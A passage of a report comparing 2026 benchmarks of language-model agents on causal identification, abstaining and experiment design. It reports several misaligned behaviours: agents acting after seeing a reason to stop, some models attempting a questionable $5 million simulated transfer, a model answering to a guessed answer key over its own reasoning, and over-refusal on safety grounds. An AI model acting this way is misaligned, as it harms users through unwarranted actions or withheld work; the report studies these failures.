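So far the cache agent has followed rules that people worked out for it. A language-model agent on its own would have to notice that it can't determine the cache's effect from its logs, and avoid acting as if it could. It would then have to choose a useful experiment and act on the result. In 2026 researchers built several tests of these skills, mostly in simulated worlds where they knew the right answers. Models did much better on some skills than on others.

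### Recognising that an effect is not identified

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested 12 models on short stories about farms, clinics and similar settings. Each story describes which factors influence which, including any unmeasured ones, and comes with data from a hidden causal model. Some questions ask for the causal graph, and others ask whether an effect is identified or how large it is. If the effect is not identified, the right answer is to abstain. Every model took two exams three times each. One exam has 100 questions in roughly the mix found in published causal studies, and the other has 200 harder questions.

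On the first exam, models drew the graph perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts, but they were much worse at working out what it implied. In the table, the abstention score is the share of correct answers among questions where either the right answer or the model's answer was to abstain. The first column covers questions that the model attempted and that had a single correct answer the data could supply.

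| Model | Answerable questions correct, realistic exam | Abstention score, realistic exam | Abstention score, hard exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 95.8% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.9% | 72.5% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 60.4% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 59.2% | 48.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 82.5% | 52.1% | 84.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.0% | 48.0% | 83.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 96.4% | 45.8% | 67.2% |
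| Kimi K3 | 96.3% | 34.4% | 48.6% |

Several models that answered nearly every answerable question on the realistic exam abstained on only about half of the unidentified ones. GPT-6 Astra was the only model that reliably judged when to answer and when to abstain on both exams. The realistic exam has just 16 unidentified questions, compared with 56 on the hard exam, so each one changes a model's abstention rate by about six percentage points. Claude Fable 5.1 also lost marks on the realistic exam because it refused some questions on safety grounds.

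An agent that recognises unidentified effects may still estimate the others poorly. Leban and colleagues combine all the tasks into one error score, where lower is better. GPT-6 Astra led the realistic exam with 0.21, ahead of GLM 5.3 with 0.27. On the hard exam, where most of the data were very noisy, GLM 5.3 led with 0.56 and GPT-6 Astra came fourth with 0.73, mainly because its confidence intervals were poor.

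The most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect was identified when it was not. This accounted for 796 wrong answers, or 59% of all reasoning errors, and 502 of the 796 involved an instrument. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation may increase soil erosion. Soil drainage affects both irrigation and erosion but is not measured. The subsidy is a valid instrument, but without further assumptions it identifies at best the effect on farmers whose decision depends on the subsidy. Most models concluded that it identified the average effect of irrigation.

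A model could make the same error in the two-cluster example from the first section. The engineers cached 70% of jobs on one cluster and 10% on the other, and the success rates were 74% and 62%. Dividing the 12-point difference in success by the 60-point difference in caching gives 0.20, which the model would report as the cache's average effect. If no job was less likely to be cached on the first cluster, 0.20 is the average effect only for the 60% of jobs that would be cached on the first cluster but not on the second. The effect on the other 40% is unknown, so the average effect across all jobs could be anywhere from −0.08 to 0.32.

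The models made this error for different reasons. Kimi K2.6 worked out that the subsidy did not identify the average effect, but gave the wrong answer because it guessed that the question came from a course with a simpler answer key. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed a linear relationship that is not in the story. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the same mistake at first but then corrected it.

Models also made the opposite error, usually when frontdoor adjustment would have worked. They treated the effect as unidentifiable because of an unmeasured common cause, although a measured intermediate step made it identifiable. On the hard exam's frontdoor questions, GPT-6 Astra made the right call 87% of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 83%, and GLM 5.3 only 31%. An agent with this weakness would run trials it doesn't need.

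### Holding back

A model can correctly classify an effect as unidentified and estimate it anyway. On the realistic exam, when the effect was unidentified, Claude Opus 4.8 answered correctly in 13 of 15 attempts at questions about identification, but abstained in one of nine when asked for an estimate. In one case from the hard exam, the instrument explained less than 1% of the variation in the treatment. The model wrote that the instrument did not identify the effect without further assumptions, then adopted such an assumption and submitted an estimate.

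These samples are small, but a larger test of agents that take actions found a similar gap between noticing a problem and stopping. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The agent should act in one task of each pair. The other task is the same except for a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail, conflicting records or a failed tool. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so always acting and always refusing both score zero, and acting at random has an expected score of at most 25%.

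Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, passing 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 nearly matched it at 59.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.4%, GPT-5.5 52.5% and GPT-4o 33.0%. On average, models were right 80.6% of the time when the right choice was to act and 59.1% when it was to abstain. Only Claude Opus 4.7 was better at abstaining than at acting. A model's skill at acting was a poor predictor of its skill at abstaining, so a model that completes more tasks won't necessarily be better at stopping when it should.

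Two findings matter for the cache agent. Models did worst when pieces of evidence conflicted, passing 28% of those pairs on average. When the problem emerged only during the task, 74% of failures came after a tool had already shown it to the agent. Some models cancelled a flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

Models were also no more careful when an action would change something. They abstained correctly in 58.5% of tasks that required a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of tasks that only called for a report. GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V4 Pro each tried to send a $5 million bank transfer that they should have questioned, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. The earlier argument that an agent can take more risks with reversible actions assumes that it treats irreversible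 ones differently, and these results give little support for that assumption.

However, none of these tasks depends on an unidentified causal effect. A careful assistant could find the reasons for stopping in the instructions, the tools or the records. The test also dates from May 2026 and includes no GPT-6 model, so it can't show whether GPT-6 Astra's good judgement about identification extends to its actions.

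Rovai's tests of CIVeX are closer to the cache agent's problem, and some of them used language models in place of CIVeX. Under adversarial confounding, Claude Opus abstained too often, while Claude Sonnet still carried out some harmful actions. In CausalDS, by contrast with Opus, most models abstained too rarely. The tasks and model versions differ, so the contrast is weak evidence about Opus in particular. But because the bias can go in either direction, an operator has to measure a model's bias on similar decisions before correcting for it.

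### Choosing the experiment

In the main task of *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), the output of a simulated system, such as a greenhouse, data centre or hospital ward, has fallen. The agent can change about 25 controls, read 26 signals and run up to 15 experiments, each on a fresh batch of 400 units. It then recommends a fix and explains the cause. The records are often misleading. In some simulations, relying on them would mean moving a control in the wrong direction. In others, a control improves the reported outcome but not the true one.

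Chen and colleagues accept an answer if the fix achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and the explanation is mostly right. GPT-6 Astra's answers passed in 43% of worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol's in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5's in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models passed in less than 4%, and some passed in none. Results varied from run to run, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed in 43%, 22% and 31% of the same 54 worlds.

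The next table shows how far the agents got in each model's first run, as a percentage of worlds. An effective control is one that acts on the cause of the problem.

| Model | Tested an effective control by itself | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
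| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67 | 63 | 33 | 33 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50 | 43 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| All 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

The two GPT-6 models nearly always found a control worth testing, but often missed the right setting or a second control that the fix needed. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed earlier, by not testing an effective control on its own or by moving it in the wrong direction. No model fixed more than 6% of the worlds with two independent causes, or more than 6% of the worlds where different subgroups needed different treatment.

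Agents did much better in a second set of tasks, where Chen and colleagues told them which comparison or decision mattered and let them collect the data. On the simplest of these questions, nine of 17 models reached at least 96% with at least one version of the agent software. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90% on the harder ones, although it almost never repaired a failing system. The question "Does the cache raise the success rate?" is closer to these questions than to the repair task. It is harder for an agent to work out why jobs are failing when the cache is only one of 25 possible causes.

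### A simple procedure almost as good as the best agent

Chen and colleagues also tried a short program with no language model. It ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with the outcome in one batch of observations. It tests the top three in both directions, then searches for the best setting of the one or two that worked best. It found a working fix in 51% of worlds. Only GPT-6 Astra did better, averaging 53% over three runs. On the full set of 540 worlds, the program fixed 52.8%, compared with 36.5% for Claude Opus 5.5.

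The program succeeds because it uses correlations only to decide what to test. It would shortlist the cache because of the 20-point gap in the logs, then test the cache both on and off, ignoring the gap from then on. This protects it from confounding that reverses the sign of an effect, but not from confounding that makes an effective control's correlation too small for the program to shortlist it.

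The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The program kept all its data, while the agents saw only their latest result, their own notes and whatever they retrieved by writing code. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the whole conversation at every turn, it fixed 65% of worlds. The program can't explain a failure well, and it fixed none of the worlds with two causes or different subgroups. Still, a company whose problem probably has a single cause could get most of the best agent's benefit from a few lines of code.

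### How agents design experiments and use the results

Once an agent in ACED had run a working fix, it recommended that fix 95% of the time, so using clear evidence was not the main difficulty in that task. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 6,727 runs by 13 models. The agent in its simulation has to find which variables directly influence an outcome, and by how much. Each case the agent observes uses part of a fixed budget, and each case in an experiment uses more. The variables have random names, so the agent can't rely on background knowledge, and none is hidden.

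Among the errors that Liu and colleagues could trace to a cause, experimental design accounted for 94.4% in worlds with linear effects and 84.5% in worlds with nonlinear effects. In these cases, the agent went wrong before making any comparison that could identify the effect. When they gave one mid-range model data from well-controlled experiments, it found the right structure in 14 of 15 worlds, compared with nine when it had the same amount of data from poorly controlled experiments.

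In the linear worlds, raising the budget 125-fold increased the success rate from 17% to 78%, mainly because agents tested more variables. Even with the largest budget, only 15% of runs included a properly controlled experiment, and with smaller budgets none did. Three models that had never run controlled experiments unprompted did so when given step-by-step instructions, but they still did worse than stronger models.

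These figures probably exaggerate how badly an agent would test the cache. A controlled experiment here holds the other variables fixed, which is necessary for measuring a direct effect. The cache agent needs the total effect, with everything else left to run as it would, and can measure it by tossing a coin for each job. Some of the errors also look more like failures of analysis than of design. In 80% of the linear runs with stored observations, agents had enough data to find the direct causes but never built an estimator.

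Acting on results is harder when the evidence is mixed. *DrugTargetWorld* (Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues, 2026) simulates medical databases of 54,000 people, with genetic data, health records and, for some of them, heart scans. An agent has to work out how to measure the disease, decide which of thousands of proteins cause it, and say whether a drug should raise or lower each causal protein. It can buy simulated laboratory experiments. Each simulated world has between zero and six causal proteins, along with others that appear causal only because of confounding or other biases.

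Nine agents each worked through 20 worlds with three different budgets, for 540 runs. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 39.98 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 35.38. Opus 5's lead came mainly from measuring the disease better, which earned it 7.2 of 10 points compared with 3.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both agents found 64% of the causal proteins on average, but no agent could reliably tell which of the other proteins were misleading. An agent that can't rule out false causes will recommend useless treatments along with good ones.

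### A program's check or the model's judgement

Deciding whether an effect is identified in a given causal graph is a solved problem. Ilya Shpitser and Pearl published a complete method in 2008, and Leban and colleagues used standard software of this kind to mark their exams. The models in CausalDS drew the graph correctly about 99% of the time, so they would have avoided most of their identification errors by passing it to such a program and following its result. Even CIVeX's simpler check, which looks only for backdoor and frontdoor adjustment, would have prevented both typical mistakes, because it would not have accepted the instrument and would have accepted the frontdoor cases.

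A program also gives the same answer every time. When Leban and colleagues had three models attempt the same tasks ten times, GPT-6 Astra's success barely varied, but GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B often passed a task on one attempt and failed it on another. An operator who tested either of those two models only once could easily overestimate its reliability.

The strongest argument for using the model's judgement is that someone has to supply the graph. The cache agent's logs do not record that the engineers looked at job size. A model given the company's documentation might flag that possibility, while a program given a graph without the dashed arc would approve the estimate. Detecting confounders that nobody has mentioned may be the most useful thing models could do, but CausalDS does not test it, because its stories mention every hidden factor, including the soil in the irrigation example.

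Statistical software does not protect against bad inputs either. In CausalDS, the agents' 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, even though the agents nearly always calculated them with standard methods. Often the estimate was close to the truth but the interval was too narrow. A lower confidence bound calculated this way would not give CIVeX's 5% guarantee.

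The evidence therefore favours splitting the work between the model and a conventional program. The model can propose the graph, list what the records might be missing and suggest what to test. The program can then decide whether the effect is identified, calculate the bounds and work out how large a trial should be. It should also be able to block the action, since the agents in AgentAbstain often went ahead after seeing a reason to stop. No one has yet used real decisions to compare this arrangement with a model working alone. Its success would depend on how often the model's graph left something out.

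### What the simulated worlds leave out

Researchers can calculate the right answer to every question in a simulated world, but to do so they leave out much of what makes the choice hard in practice. ACED has no measurement error and no effects that develop over time. It also assigns the controls' roles at random, so that knowing about greenhouses or data centres doesn't help. In a real data centre, an engineer's knowledge of caches would often narrow the search, so agents might do better in practice than these scores suggest. They might also do worse, because a real trial can lose data, interfere with other work or take weeks.

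The table compares the tests with the three-way choice between acting, abstaining and experimenting.

| Test | Can abstaining be right? | Can the agent experiment? | Does the main score count what experiments cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalDS | Yes | No | – |
| AgentAbstain | Yes | No | – |
| ACED, repair task | No | Yes, up to 15 times | No |
| Causal Discovery Bench | No | Yes, within a budget | No |
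| DrugTargetWorld | Yes, if no protein is causal | Yes, within a budget | No |

ACED scores an agent zero whether it recommends a harmful fix or recommends nothing, so an agent loses nothing by guessing. It also ignores what happens to the units in the experiments, so an agent could ruin all 400 units in every batch and still get full marks. Causal Discovery Bench puts a price on each case and measures separately how efficiently agents spend, but an agent with a fixed budget only has to decide how to use it. None of these tests requires an agent to decide whether a trial is worth its cost, given how many later decisions would benefit.

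AgentAbstain's paired design would suit such a test. Two versions of the cache problem could differ only in the number of jobs due. With the uniform prior and each trial job counted as the loss of one success, an agent with 50 jobs to come should turn the cache on without a trial. With a million to come, it should first test about 354 jobs with the cache and 354 without it. An agent that ran the same trial in both versions, or no trial in either, would fail the pair.
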